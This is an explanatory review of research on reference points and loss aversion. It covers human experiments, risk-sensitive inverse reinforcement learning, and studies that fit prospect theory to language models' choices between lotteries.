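Subject 50 almost certainly used MaxMin, but subject 17 was harder to classify, with about a 60 per cent probability of using the option itself as the reference point and 25 per cent of using MinMax. For 107 of the 139 people, one rule had a probability of at least 50 per cent, and around 70 per cent of those people used the status quo or MaxMin. The other 32 may have switched between rules or used one outside the model.

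How to interpret the estimates of λ depends on the rule people were using. The median was 2.24 for people classed under MaxMin and 0.50 for those under MinMax, who gave gains twice the weight of losses. It was 1.51 for people classed under the status quo, but we can learn almost nothing about them from that figure, because they faced no losses under that rule and their choices couldn't reveal λ. The estimate instead reflects the remaining probability that they were using some other rule.

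Baillon and colleagues tested whether the six rules were enough by fitting the model to 69 questions and predicting the answer to the one left out. The model predicted about 70 per cent of these answers correctly. Since people gave the same answer to a repeated question about as often, the researchers concluded that the remaining errors were probably noise. But a better rule could still improve the predictions. If everyone picked their preferred option 81 per cent of the time, their repeated answers would match 69 per cent of the time, but a perfect model would predict 81 per cent of answers correctly.

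They left out goals and past outcomes because a model that includes these needs information beyond the payoffs and probabilities on offer. They also didn't use probabilities below 5 per cent, and they doubt whether MaxMin would do as well when the worst outcome is very unlikely. For example, someone may still expect to receive the money despite a one-in-a-million chance of getting nothing.

### Expectations as the reference point

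Kőszegi and Rabin's theory is the main one that economists use when they apply reference dependence, so the weak support for it matters. Baillon and colleagues put support for expectation-based rules at 20 per cent at most, although their estimates for the two such rules, the option itself and expected value, add up to 26 per cent. The 20 per cent for the option itself also depends on adding probability weighting, which Kőszegi and Rabin left out. When Baillon and colleagues removed probability weighting from both expectation-based rules, the share for the option itself fell to 10 per cent and the share for MaxMin rose to 44 per cent.

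Measuring an option against itself can also produce strange choices. Someone with λ = 2.25, no curvature and no probability weighting would turn down a free ticket with a 10 per cent chance of $100. The expected payoff is worth 10, but comparing the ticket with itself adds a 9 per cent chance of gaining $100, worth 9, and a 9 per cent chance of losing $100, worth −20.25. The total is −1.25. In the experiment, people who chose a plainly worse option at least once were more likely to use this rule (30 per cent, against 18 per cent for everyone else).

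But the experiment isn't a direct test of the theory. Kőszegi and Rabin proposed this version for decisions with a long wait between choice and outcome, such as buying insurance, where people have time to get used to what they expect. In another version, the reference point is whichever option the person prefers. Baillon and colleagues couldn't estimate that version because of the circularity described earlier.

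Evidence from other studies on whether expectations serve as reference points is mixed. Baillon and colleagues cite studies that support the idea, including work by Crawford and Meng on the hours of New York cab drivers and by Card and Dahl on family violence and unexpected football results. They also cite contrary evidence, including a study by Allen and colleagues in which marathon runners' finishing times bunch just under round numbers, which looks more like the effect of a goal than of a forecast. Abeler and colleagues interpreted their experiment on effort as support for Kőszegi and Rabin's theory, but Baillon and colleagues show that MaxMin fits the same data.

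### The sure option as the reference point

Mellers and Yin propose that when people choose between a sure thing and a gamble, the sure thing is their reference point. In the disease problem, the reference point is therefore 200 lives saved or 400 lives lost, depending on how the problem is framed. The MaxMin rule, which uses the best of the options' worst outcomes, gives the same reference point if the sure amount lies between the gamble's best and worst outcomes.

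Mellers and Yin think people can feel good or bad about the reference point itself, and they measured these feelings with ratings from −5 (extremely bad) to 5 (extremely good). In one question, people chose between a job in a place with an average winter temperature of 40°F and a job with an even chance of 20°F or 60°F. They then rated each job and each possible temperature. Mellers and Yin call someone loss-averse if their rating drops more from 40°F to 20°F than it rises from 40°F to 60°F, and gain-seeking if it rises more.

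This study of 776 people also covered salaries, commutes and city safety. Of those who felt good about the sure job, 84 per cent were loss-averse, compared with 13 per cent of those who felt bad about it. The disease problem produced a similar pattern. It also cast doubt on the usual assumption that the reference point r is neutral, since people rated "0 lives saved" at −4.52 and "0 lives lost" at 4.62.

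Part of this pattern could come from the rating scale. Someone who rates the sure job at 4 can go up by only one point but down by nine, so they will tend to look loss-averse. Someone who starts at −4 will tend to look gain-seeking for the same reason.

Mellers and Yin report that their theory accounted for 85 per cent of people in the jobs study, against 74 per cent for prospect theory. For the disease problem the figures were 83 and 73 per cent, and for a set of coin-toss bets they were 78 and 59 per cent. The comparison favours their theory because it used each person's own ratings of the two options, collected just after they chose, while prospect theory had to make one prediction for everyone who saw the same question. It is unsurprising that people choose the option they rate higher. The ratings also don't show that the sure thing is the reference point, because Mellers and Yin assumed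 that when they calculated who was loss-averse.

### How loss-averse are people?

Researchers often compare a model's λ with the human figure, but they disagree about what that figure is. *Meta-analysis of Empirical Estimates of Loss Aversion* (Brown, Imai and colleagues, 2024) combined 607 estimates from 150 articles and found a mean of 1.96, with a 95 per cent probability that the true value lies between 1.82 and 2.10. *A Meta-Analysis of Loss Aversion in Risky Contexts* (Walasek, Mullett and Stewart, 2018) put it at 1.31, and only six of its 19 studies found significant loss aversion. A re-analysis by Yechiam and Zeif puts it at 1.07 for lotteries that had symmetric gains and losses and were not shown in order of size. A model with a λ of 1.5 would be less loss-averse than people by the first figure and more loss-averse by the other two.

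The meta-analyses differ partly in which studies they include. Brown and colleagues covered a much broader literature, used looser criteria, and approximated or imputed missing standard errors. The design of the original experiments also matters.

One reason is the range of amounts used in the experiment. Suppose the experiment offers coin tosses with gains of up to $40 and losses of up to $20, and someone judges each amount by where it falls in its range. A $20 gain and a $10 loss are both in the middle, so this person treats them as equal and appears to have a λ of 2. If the ranges are swapped, the same person appears to have a λ of 0.5. Walasek and Stewart showed in 2015 that changing the ranges can make loss aversion disappear or even reverse. *Acceptance of mixed gambles is sensitive to the range of gains*, a reply to critics of that result, concludes that λ estimated in this way does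 not reliably measure loss aversion.

An ordered list could have a similar effect. If the loss stays at $10 while the gain rises from $10 to $30, a person who starts accepting around the middle of the list will seem to have a λ of 2, whatever their actual loss aversion.

Ert and Erev (2013), in *On the descriptive value of loss aversion in decisions under risk*, identify six features of experiments that make loss aversion more likely to appear. One is presenting the safe option as the status quo. People tend to reject a bet when the alternative is not playing, but this tendency disappears when the same choice is presented as one between two abstract options. Another is stating payoffs in large numbers. A third is a safe option that pays out more often than the gamble, because someone who only wants to come out ahead as often as possible will then look loss-averse.

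Loss aversion seems weaker when stakes are small. FORRT's replication database entry *Moderating Loss Aversion* describes work by Zeif and Yechiam (2022), who reproduced an earlier finding of loss aversion with its original method. They then ran five studies with 2,001 people, using symmetric gains and losses in random order, and found no loss aversion for small amounts.

Researchers in these disputes usually assume that r is zero. A person whose reference point is well below zero would treat a small loss as a smaller gain, and an experimenter who assumed r = 0 would conclude that they aren't loss-averse. Baillon and colleagues suggest, as a partial remedy, that every choice include an option whose worst outcome is zero. People who follow MaxMin will then have r = 0 as well, provided the other option can lose money.

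### Running the experiment on a language model

Most studies of language models measure attitudes to risk around a baseline that the prompt supplies. Guerzoni (2025), for instance, estimated loss aversion for two models, Gemma 7B and Qwen, and compared it with human benchmarks. Such an estimate depends on the reference point r but doesn't show which reference rule the model follows. The design proposed below adapts Baillon and colleagues' method to identify that rule.

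Baillon and colleagues had to assume that people in Moldova treated each choice separately from the others. With a model, a researcher can ensure this by asking every question in a fresh context, with no record of earlier answers. The researcher can also easily repeat questions, whereas each person in Moldova answered most questions only once. With 200 runs of each question, the standard error on the share of safe choices is at most 3.5 percentage points.

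But running one model 200 times is more like asking one person 200 times than asking 200 people. Repeating a question also can't help distinguish the rules if they all predict the same answer. Adding questions and wording them in more ways is more useful than adding runs.

The wording of questions needs particular care because it can change a language model's choices. *Mind the (DH) Gap!* (2026) compares 20 language models and finds two groups. The choices of conversational models depend on the order of the options and on whether the prompt describes gains or losses. Reasoning models are largely insensitive to both and come closer to maximising the expected payoff. A study of reference rules could use, say, 30 wordings of each question and treat each wording as Baillon and colleagues treated a person. The hierarchical model would then estimate how often the language model follows each rule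 across wordings. Averaging over all 30 wordings would hide the difference if the language model used MaxMin under half of them and the status quo under the rest.

The status quo is harder to define for a model, which has no wallet and gets no participation fee. The prompt could give it an opening balance and describe the options as final balances. Suppose the choice is between ending with $600 for sure and an even chance of ending with $500 or $700. With parameter values typical of people, an agent that follows the status quo rule takes the $600 if it starts with $500, because every outcome is then a gain or no change. If it starts with $700, it gambles. A MaxMin agent's reference point is $600 in both cases, so it takes the sure $600 whatever the opening balance. Changing the opening balance distinguishes the two rules without changing the final balances, but it also puts a possible baseline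 in the prompt.

A researcher who controls the prompt can also test rules that Baillon and colleagues left out. They couldn't know what goals their subjects had in mind. The researcher can add a target of $700 or a record of last month's results to some prompts, and include "the target" and "the last result" among the candidate rules.

Baillon and colleagues published all 70 of their questions, so a model might answer them from memory. The researcher should generate new questions with the same search procedure and use unfamiliar settings, such as choices over hours of machine time or crates of stock. Asking the published questions as well would show whether the model answers them differently from the new ones.

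The candidates should also include an agent that maximises expected payoff. A reference point makes no difference to such an agent, so its choices fit all six rules equally well, and a researcher who reported only the highest-scoring rule would be reporting noise. Reasoning models could plausibly behave like such an agent. Researchers can check for this by including questions where a given rule rejects the option with the higher expected payoff.

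Before testing a real model, the researcher should run the whole procedure on simulated agents whose rules are known. These should include agents whose rules aren't on the list, such as the one described earlier that has no reference point but puts extra weight on bad outcomes. If the procedure classifies that agent as MaxMin with high confidence, it would make the same mistake with a language model.

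## Inverse reinforcement learning that allows for risk attitudes

The people in Baillon and colleagues' experiment answered 70 separate questions. An AI agent usually works through a task in many steps, and an observer may have only a log of what it did. Inverse reinforcement learning takes such logs, called demonstrations, which record the situations an agent faced and the action it took in each, and looks for a reward function that would explain them. The standard version assumes that the agent maximises its expected total reward, perhaps with some noise, and is therefore risk-neutral.

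If a model wrongly assumes that an agent is risk-neutral, the agent's attitude to risk ends up in the inferred reward. Suppose a courier can cross town by a ring road, which always takes 40 minutes, or by a bridge, which takes 20 minutes three times in four and 80 minutes otherwise. The bridge is faster on average (35 minutes), but the courier dislikes the risk of a long delay and always takes the ring road. A risk-neutral model can explain this only by giving the ring road a bonus worth at least five minutes. If the city then repairs the bridge so that it always takes 37 minutes, the model predicts that the courier will stay on the ring road, but she would switch to the bridge.

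Risk-sensitive inverse reinforcement learning models the agent's attitude to risk as a separate component. Researchers have represented this attitude with a learning rule, a set of probabilities or a utility function, and the choice determines whether the method could find a reference point.

### A learner that treats surprises as gains and losses

Ratliff and Mazumdar (2017), in *Inverse Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning*, model the agent as a Q-learner. A Q-learner keeps an estimate, Q, of the total future reward from each action in each situation. After every step it compares the result with that estimate:

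y = reward + δ × (best Q in the new situation) − Q

Here y is the prediction error and δ is the discount rate. An ordinary Q-learner adds a fraction of y to its estimate. Ratliff and Mazumdar's agent first passes y through a prospect-theory value function, v(y), with separate curvatures and weights for gains and losses. The ratio of the loss weight to the gain weight corresponds to λ.

The function's reference level, y₀, applies to prediction errors rather than to money. With y₀ at 0, an outcome is a gain if it exceeds the agent's current estimate and a loss if it falls short. Suppose an agent expects $1,000 a day and treats each day as a separate task. Suppose also that λ is 2.25, v has no curvature, and the agent adds a tenth of v(y) to its estimate after each day. A $700 day is then a loss of $300 and lowers the estimate by $67.50, while a $1,300 day would raise it by only $30.

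Ratliff and Mazumdar don't list y₀ among the parameters to fit, and they set it to 0 in their experiments. They also set to 0 the acceptance level, a constant that the agent subtracts from v(y) at every update. They note that either constant on its own can be recentred on 0 without loss of generality. Once the acceptance level is 0, y₀ can't be inferred from choices in a task that never ends, because changing y₀ shifts every estimate by the same amount and doesn't affect their ranking.

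To fit the other parameters, the observer needs the demonstrations, the rewards and the odds of moving from one situation to another. The procedure runs as follows:

1. Guess the curvatures and the weights on gains and losses.
2. Calculate the estimates that an agent with those parameters would reach after unlimited learning.
3. Turn the estimates into probabilities of each action, using a choice sensitivity like θ.
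4. Calculate how probable the demonstrated actions are, and how that probability would change with each parameter.
5. Adjust the parameters in the direction that improves the fit, and repeat until the improvement stops.

The output is a set of parameters and a policy. Ratliff and Mazumdar's main technical result is that the gradient needed in the fourth step exists almost everywhere and can be found by solving an equation much like the one for Q. The search can still stop at a poor solution, so in their first experiment they started it from five random guesses and kept the best result. They also had to smooth the value function slightly, because with curvature below 1 its slope is infinite at y₀.

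Both of Ratliff and Mazumdar's experiments use simulated agents. In the first, an agent moves around a grid in which one square gives a reward of 1 at every step forever, another gives a reward of −1 at every step forever, and 7 per cent of moves go in a direction the agent didn't choose. They recorded 1,000 journeys by each of several agents and compared the fitted policies with the true ones, on a scale where 0 means identical and 1 means no overlap. The average distance was between 0.015 and 0.047 with the original value function, and between 0.010 and 0.013 with the smoothed one. In a separate test, quadrupling the number of journeys roughly halved the distance.

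They also deliberately fitted a wrong model. The true agent had λ = 2, with curvature of 0.7 for gains and 0.9 for losses, and they fitted an exponential function, which has no kink, to 10,000 of its journeys. The distance rose to 0.054, from 0.015 with the right model, but the fitted agent's most likely path was still the same as the true agent's. An observer who checked only that path would have had no reason to suspect a reference point.

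The second experiment simulates passengers in Washington, DC, at 5 a.m., using travel times and surge prices from Uber. Every three minutes, the passenger either takes the ride or waits to see whether the price changes. The fitted policies were again close to the true ones (distances of 0.006 to 0.013), and passengers with a higher λ were more likely to take the ride. The reference point y₀ applies to prediction errors, so a bad ride is a gain for a passenger who expected a worse one. Ratliff and Mazumdar instead describe positive rewards as gains and negative ones as losses, because y₀ is 0.

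### Coherent risk measures

Singh, Lacotte and colleagues (2017), in *Risk-sensitive Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Semi- and Non-Parametric Methods*, represent caution as pessimism about probabilities. Their agent gives each uncertain cost a score and picks the option with the lowest one. The score has to be a coherent risk measure, which means that it meets four conditions:

- If one cost is never higher than another, whatever happens, its score isn't higher either.
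- Adding a constant to every possible cost adds the same constant to the score.
- Multiplying every possible cost by a positive number multiplies the score by that number.
- The score for two costs together is no more than the sum of their separate scores, so spreading risk never looks worse.

The average of the worst 10 per cent of costs is one such measure. An older theorem shows that each of these measures equals the highest expected cost across a set of probability distributions, called the risk envelope.

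Singh and colleagues tested their method on a driving game in which a leading car does nothing, accelerates or brakes (30 per cent each) or changes lanes (10 per cent). Suppose that following it closely carries a penalty of 10 if it brakes and none otherwise, while hanging back always carries a penalty of 4. A risk-neutral driver follows closely, because the expected penalty at the true odds is 3. A driver whose envelope includes distributions with up to a 50 per cent chance of braking scores following closely at 5, which is worse than 4, and so hangs back.

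When the observer knows the costs, it starts with every possible distribution and uses each demonstration to rule some out. If a driver follows closely, for example, the envelope can't include a distribution that gives braking more than a 40 per cent chance, because following closely would then score above 4. For continuous controls such as acceleration, Singh and colleagues find which distributions to rule out by solving a linear programme for each demonstration. In a simulation with three possible disturbances, about 20 demonstrations brought the remaining set close to the true envelope. Singh and colleagues also prove that with unlimited demonstrations and suitably convex costs, the remaining set predicts the agent's actions exactly, though it may still differ from the true envelope.

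The method can also estimate the costs, which makes it the only one of the three to recover both what the agent values and how it treats risk. Singh and colleagues write the cost as a weighted sum of features, such as distance from the car in front, and first estimate the products of weights and probabilities. They scale the weights to add up to 1, as the probabilities must, so they can then separate the two by summing the products. They can choose the scale because, under the second and third conditions, the zero point and unit of cost don't affect the agent's choices.

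Driving involves a series of decisions, so they used a different fitting step for the driving game. They fixed the directions of the envelope's faces, then found the face positions and cost weights that made the observed driving most probable. The model driver plans ahead in two stages of 1.5 seconds each, choosing from 15 movements in the first stage and five in the second.

Ten people played, using a steering wheel and pedals, and tried to follow the leading car as closely as they could without hitting it. The leading car started a new manoeuvre every 1.5 seconds, and the players weren't told how likely each one was. After a minute of practice, each person drove for one minute to supply training data and another to test the predictions. Some stayed close behind the leading car, but one highly cautious driver kept about six car lengths back on average. For this driver, the risk-sensitive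 model predicted the distance between the cars about 22 per cent better than a risk-neutral one. The risk-neutral model still did clearly better in four of the 51 test segments. The fitted envelope gave too much weight to braking and too little to accelerating.

An observer using this model can't distinguish caution from a mistaken belief that the leader brakes half the time. Singh and colleagues consider it an advantage that one model covers both aversion to risk and aversion to unknown odds, which they illustrate with the Ellsberg paradox. One urn holds 50 red and 50 black balls, and another holds 100 in an unknown mix. People prefer to bet on the first urn whichever colour wins, and no utility function can explain that. A risk envelope that runs from 40 to 60 per cent red for the unknown urn can explain it, because the worst case is then a 40 per cent chance of winning with either colour,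 compared with 50 per cent for the first urn. But an observer who wants to know how an agent treats risk would have to tell it the odds and check that it believes them.

### A utility function over total return

Lazzati and Metelli return to expected utility but apply it to the whole task. Their agent chooses the policy with the highest expected value of U(total reward), where U can be any continuous function that always rises. (They describe a 2024 model by Cao and colleagues that instead applies utility to the reward at each stage.)

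An agent of this kind may act differently depending on how much it has already earned. Lazzati and Metelli give the example of choosing between €50 for sure and a gamble that pays €150 or nothing. They expect that most people would take the sure money if they had earned nothing so far, but would gamble if they already had €1,000. The observer therefore has to treat the running total as part of the situation when calculating the agent's best policy.

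U can also be a prospect-theory value function with a fixed r. In some simulations, Lazzati and Metelli used a U of roughly this shape, which curves upwards for low totals and downwards for high ones.

They assume that the observer knows the rewards and only has to find U. Their first algorithm tests a U that the observer proposes. In each environment, it calculates how much expected utility the agent lost by not following the best policy for that U. It accepts the U if these losses add up to less than a threshold. The second algorithm searches for a U that fits. It starts with any rising curve, finds the best policy for it and compares that policy's total rewards with the agent's. It then lowers the curve at totals that the policy reaches more often than the agent did, and raises it at totals that the agent reached more often. It adjusts the curve so that it never falls, then repeats the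 process.

Many different curves for U usually fit the same behaviour. If an agent takes $50 for sure over an even chance of $100 or nothing, and U(0) is 0, we learn only that U(50) is at least half of U(100). If nothing in the environment is random, U has no effect on which policy is best, so we learn nothing about U. Lazzati and Metelli prove that two utilities can fit the same behaviour perfectly but have no best policy in common once the odds or the rewards change. An observer who saw the agent's best policies for every possible set of odds and rewards could identify U exactly, even with only three situations, two actions and two steps. More environments help because each adds comparisons. For example, if the agent is indifferent between $50 for sure and a 60 per cent chance of $100, U(50) must be 0.6 times U(100).

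In a test with people, they asked 15 members of their lab how they would play a game with five steps and four levels. At each step, a player could collect the level's normal pay, collect double with a one-in-five risk of dropping a level, or earn nothing for a one-in-three chance of moving up. Play began at the second level, where normal pay was €30, and the top level paid €500. The researchers asked each person about 33 combinations of level, step and money earned so far. Ten of the 15 changed their choice at least once when only the money earned so far differed.

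Lazzati and Metelli then measured how far each person's policy fell short of the best one under various utilities. The average shortfall was 28 per cent for a straight line, 13 per cent for a square root and 45 per cent for a square. It was 22 per cent for utilities fitted to each person's answers to separate questions about gambles. This measure favours curves that flatten out, so the square root's low shortfall may not mean that people were risk-averse. If a policy earned a guaranteed amount 28 per cent below the best guaranteed amount, its shortfall would be 28 per cent on the straight line, 15 per cent on the square root and 48 per cent on the square, close to the reported averages.

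The results also show how little one environment can reveal about a person's risk attitude. Three participants' policies were within about 1 per cent of the best under each of the linear, square-root and square utility functions. When the researchers ran their search algorithm on one participant's choices, the position of the fitted curve depended on the starting curve, and one fitted curve was flat between €1,000 and €3,000. It was probably flat because the choices contained almost no information about totals that high, not because the participant was indifferent between winning €1,000 and €3,000.

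### What the three models can represent

For each of three coin flips, the table shows the sure amount that each model's agent values as much as the flip. The Q-learner has λ = 2.25 and no curvature, and has finished learning. The coherent risk measure is the average of a gamble's mean and the mean of its worst half. The utility agent has r = 0, α = 0.88 and λ = 2.25.

| Agent | Win $100 or nothing | Win $300 or $200 | Lose $100 or nothing |
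|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learner | 30.8 | 230.8 | −69.2 |
| Coherent risk measure | 25 | 225 | −75 |
| Utility over total return | 45.5 | 249.4 | −45.5 |

All three agents would take a sure $50 over the first flip. The last flip is the same as the first with $100 taken off each outcome. For the Q-learner and the agent with the coherent risk measure, adding a constant to every outcome changes the valuation by that constant, so both must value the last flip at exactly $100 less than the first. Both would accept a certain loss of $50 to avoid the last flip, so they avoid risk among losses as well as gains, and only the utility agent shows the reflection effect.

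By definition, a coherent risk measure shifts one-for-one with the outcomes. The Q-learner's formula contains a reference level, but its estimate of an option also moves with the outcomes, and the kink moves with that estimate. For a single gamble, with no curvature and λ of at least 1, the Q-learner's valuation meets all four conditions for a coherent risk measure. The moving baseline can be observed only while the agent is still learning from feedback, and Ratliff and Mazumdar's procedure assumes that learning has finished.

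The utility model has the opposite limitation. It can have a bend at a fixed total, but a MaxMin agent's reference point changes with the options on offer. Lazzati and Metelli's method assumes one U for all environments, so it may find no curve that fits such an agent in all of them. That failure would suggest that r is changing, although an agent's mistaken beliefs about the odds could also cause it.

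### Choosing which situations to show the agent

A log may not contain the choices that would distinguish these agents. Suppose the observer can replace the sure $50 in the first flip with another amount. Offering $10 or $60 wouldn't distinguish them, because all three would make the same choice. At $35, the utility agent gambles and the other two take the money. At $28, the Q-learner gambles and the agent with the coherent risk measure doesn't.

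Active querying automates this. The observer lists the candidates, calculates what each predicts the agent would do in every situation the experiment could create, and picks the situation where the predictions differ most. After seeing what the agent does, the observer lowers the probability of the candidates that predicted something else, then repeats. Cheng and colleagues design whole environments this way, and according to Lazzati and Metelli, Chen and colleagues (2019) added active learning to an earlier version of Singh and colleagues' method. Ratliff and Mazumdar point out that the most informative situations may be so risky that the agent refuses to take part. This matters less for an AI agent in a simulated task, where the experimenter can leave out the option to quit.

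### Applying the methods to a trained agent

These researchers tested their methods on people and on simulations whose parameters they had chosen. A trained AI agent is easier to study in one respect, because an experimenter can build as many new environments as the analysis needs. But Ratliff and Mazumdar's method and Lazzati and Metelli's both require knowing the agent's rewards. Developers may know the reward function they used in training, though the agent may have learned to pursue something else. Both methods also have to recalculate the best policy for every candidate, which is practical in a small game but not for an agent that writes emails and negotiates with suppliers.

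An experimenter can change only the running total, as Lazzati and Metelli's study did, without any of that calculation. Suppose a shop agent has reached the last day of the month and can either make $1,000 of sales for certain or run a promotion that brings in $2,000 or nothing at even odds. If the agent's r is $120,000 and it has the usual human α and λ, it runs the promotion when the month's total is $117,000, because every possible result is below r. At $119,000 it takes the certain sales, which bring it exactly to r. The Q-learner and the coherent-risk agent would each make the same choice at both totals. An agent whose risk aversion steadily declines as it earns more, like the people in Lazzati and Metelli's €50 example, could only change in the other direction, from caution at the lower total to gambling at the higher one. The experimenter can vary the total until the agent's choice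 changes, without mentioning $120,000.

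## Fitting prospect theory to language models' choices between lotteries

The running-total test needs an agent that works through a month of sales. Most studies of language models' attitudes to risk use a much simpler task, a one-off choice between lotteries in which the prompt labels each outcome as a gain or a loss. Marks and Vollberg, for example, offered models a choice between a "Guaranteed £0" and an even chance to "WIN" one amount or "LOSE" another. Those words, like plus and minus signs, give the model a reference point of zero, so these studies can only estimate how it treats risk around zero.

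### From lotteries to parameters

Researchers use lotteries with only gains, only losses or, to estimate loss aversion (λ), both. They ask each question many times because a model's answers vary from run to run.

Some researchers use price lists, in which one amount changes step by step until the model switches options. The switching point gives a certainty equivalent, and they fit a curve to the certainty equivalents by regression. Others ask separate two-option questions and use maximum likelihood to find the parameter values that make the model's choices most probable.

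The search returns values even when the formula describes the choices poorly, so researchers also need to check the fit. One check is the average gap between the predicted and actual share of safe choices. Another is McFadden's R², which measures how much better the fitted formula predicts the choices than a simple baseline such as a coin toss. It is 0 for no improvement and 1 for perfect prediction.

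A formula can be right and still have a low R². If a model takes the safe option 60 per cent of the time on every question, a formula that predicts exactly 60 per cent has an R² of only 0.03 against a coin toss, because no formula can predict such noisy choices much better than a coin toss does.

The choice of questions matters as much as the fitting. Two of the studies below use a design that the economists Tanaka, Camerer and Nguyen developed for research in Vietnam. Only seven of its 35 questions involve losses. In each of those seven, both options are 50-50 gambles, and the last column of the table gives the λ above which an agent with α = 0.6 prefers the safer option.

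| Question | Safer option | Riskier option | λ above which the agent takes the safer option |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | win 25 or lose 4 | win 30 or lose 21 | 0.2 |
| 2 | win 4 or lose 4 | win 30 or lose 21 | 1.4 |
| 3 | win 1 or lose 4 | win 30 or lose 21 | 1.7 |
| 4 | win 1 or lose 4 | win 30 or lose 16 | 2.2 |
| 5 | win 1 or lose 8 | win 30 or lose 16 | 3.7 |
| 6 | win 1 or lose 8 | win 30 or lose 14 | 4.8 |
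| 7 | win 1 or lose 8 | win 30 or lose 11 | 9.1 |

An agent that takes the safer option in the first four questions and the riskier one in the rest has a λ between 2.2 and 3.7. But no question has a threshold between 0.2 and 1.4, so an agent with a λ of 0.3, which gives losses little weight, prefers the same options as an agent with a λ of 1.3. The design suits people with a λ of about 2, but it is poor at showing whether a language model's λ is above or below 1.

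Fitting also requires a value for r, and these studies set it at zero. If a model followed another reference rule, this would distort the estimates of its other parameters. Suppose a MaxMin agent has the usual human α and λ and doesn't distort probabilities. It values an even chance of £10 or nothing at £2.85, so a researcher who assumed r = 0 would estimate α at 0.55 instead of 0.88. To avoid an even chance of losing £10 or nothing, the agent would accept a certain loss of up to £7.15, and the same researcher would estimate α at 2.1. A large difference between the curvatures for gains and losses could therefore mean that the assumed r is wrong. In the two models that Marks and Vollberg studied most closely, the two curvatures differed by at most 0.08.

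### The first fits, in 2024

Jia, Yuan and colleagues (2024), in *Decision-Making Behavior Evaluation Framework for LLMs under Uncertain Context*, gave GPT-4 Turbo, Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.0 Pro the type of price list used by Tanaka and colleagues, 300 times each. They noted where each model switched from one lottery to the other, worked out the range of parameter values that could explain the switches, and took the midpoint. They concluded that the models were generally averse to risk and loss and overweighted small probabilities, as people do, though to very different degrees. Their method has no term for noise, so it treats a careless answer as a preference.

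Ross, Kim and Lo (2024), in *LLM economicus?*, began by testing whether nine models switched consistently between the options in a price list. Only GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo did. Both were less loss-averse than people. When choosing between losses, GPT-4 Turbo sought risk, as people tend to, while GPT-4 avoided it. But GPT-4 Turbo was less reliable on those questions and sometimes made a riskier choice than its stated strategy called for, so some of its apparent risk-seeking may have been error.

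### Replacing the numbers with words

Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Prospect Theory Fails for LLMs*, tested whether the theory describes these models at all. They used five open models with between 7 and 32 billion parameters (here, the adjustable numbers inside the network). In the first of three stages, they asked each model the 35 questions 256 times and told it to answer without reasoning. They considered a fit reliable if the average error was no more than 0.20 (20 percentage points) and R² was at least 0.10.

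| Model | α | λ (95% interval) | Average error | R² | Reliable fit? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 0.53 | 0.57 (0.45 to 0.69) | 0.16 | 0.13 | yes |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.43 | 0.01 (0.01 to 0.58) | 0.05 | 0.12 | yes |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.59 | 0.01 (0.01 to 0.13) | 0.33 | 0.09 | no |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.50 | 1.91 (1.80 to 2.01) | 0.26 | 0.07 | no |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.60 | 1.21 (1.13 to 1.30) | 0.16 | 0.23 | yes |

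The table gives little support to Wang and colleagues' conclusion that larger models fit prospect theory better, or to their recommendation to use models with at least 14 billion parameters. The largest model has the highest R², but both 7-billion-parameter models pass the test and the 14-billion-parameter model fails it.

Wang and colleagues also conclude that some models are more sensitive to losses and others to gains, because λ is below 1 for some and above 1 for others. But Mistral's 0.57 and Qwen2.5-32B's 1.21 both lie between the λ values at which the preferred option changes in the first two mixed questions, so they imply the same preferred option in all seven. The two estimates differ only because the models picked the options at different frequencies. To estimate λ from those frequencies, they used a formula without a choice sensitivity parameter, which is equivalent to fixing θ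 at 1 for every model.

The second stage measured the probability each model attached to words such as "likely". One option gave a numerical chance of winning $100, and the other described the chance in words. The researchers varied the number until the model chose each option half the time. By this measure, "likely" meant 65 per cent to Qwen2.5-32B and 5 per cent to Qwen2.5-7B, compared with about 80 per cent for people. The models still tended to give "almost certain" the highest probability.

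In the third stage, Wang and colleagues replaced numbers in the original lotteries with such words and fitted the theory again. They used four versions, which differed in which options had words. The estimates of α mostly stayed fairly stable, but λ changed a lot. For Qwen2.5-32B, it ranged from 0.95 to 2.01.

λ also moved in the first version, where only the gain questions had words and the seven mixed questions kept their numbers. Mistral's λ fell from 0.57 to 0.01, and Qwen2.5-7B's rose from 0.01 to 4.00, with an interval that covered everything in between. How the models interpreted words in the mixed lotteries therefore can't explain all of the movement. The models could see some of their earlier choices, which may have affected later ones. λ may also have shifted to compensate for changes in the other parameters.

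The words didn't always match the numbers closely either. For Qwen2.5-32B, "somewhat likely" and "almost certain" replaced 10 and 90 per cent, but the second stage estimated that the model treated them as 32 and 68 per cent, after scaling to add up to 100. Refitting the theory used these adjusted figures, but the model was still facing a different gamble from the numerical one.

Wang and colleagues later revised the paper, adding GPT-5-Mini and Gemini-2.5-Flash, which they allowed to reason but not to calculate expected values. The revised version concludes more narrowly that the theory passes the fit test for some models but not others in this one controlled setting. Researchers should check the fit and its stability before treating λ as a trait of the model.

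### Choices and reported feelings in newer models

Marks and Vollberg tested nine post-trained models in June 2026, with stakes from 20p to £12. Their prompts didn't forbid calculation, and the limit on answer length left plenty of room for it. Each model went through the experiment 30 times and made 90 choices each time, a third of them mixed. The table shows how often each model took gambles with a higher expected value than the sure option, and how often it took gambles with a lower one. The estimates of λ come from the mixed choices, and R² measures the fit to all choices.

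| Model | Gambled when gamble was better | Gambled when gamble was worse | λ | R² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 99.9% | 0.2% | 1.03 | 0.81 |
| GPT-5.2 | 99.2% | 2.6% | 1.08 | 0.73 |
| Grok 4.3 | 97.2% | 8.6% | 1.08 | 0.66 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 96.9% | 5.6% | 1.04 | 0.71 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 94.3% | 10.0% | 1.05 | 0.65 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 83.5% | 10.8% | 1.19 | 0.46 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 82.9% | 53.6% | 0.88 | 0.21 |
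| Llama 3.1 70B | 73.0% | 21.2% | 1.03 | 0.25 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 31.9% | 22.8% | 1.59 | −0.13 |

The models probably differ less in λ than the full range of 0.88 to 1.59 suggests, because both extremes come from the models with the worst fits. The other seven models have a λ between 1.03 and 1.19. Of the two with the worst fits, Llama 4 Maverick refused most gambles, good or bad, and GPT-4o-mini accepted more than half of the bad ones. R² can be negative here because the baseline is the model's overall rate of gambling, which may predict its choices better than prospect theory does.

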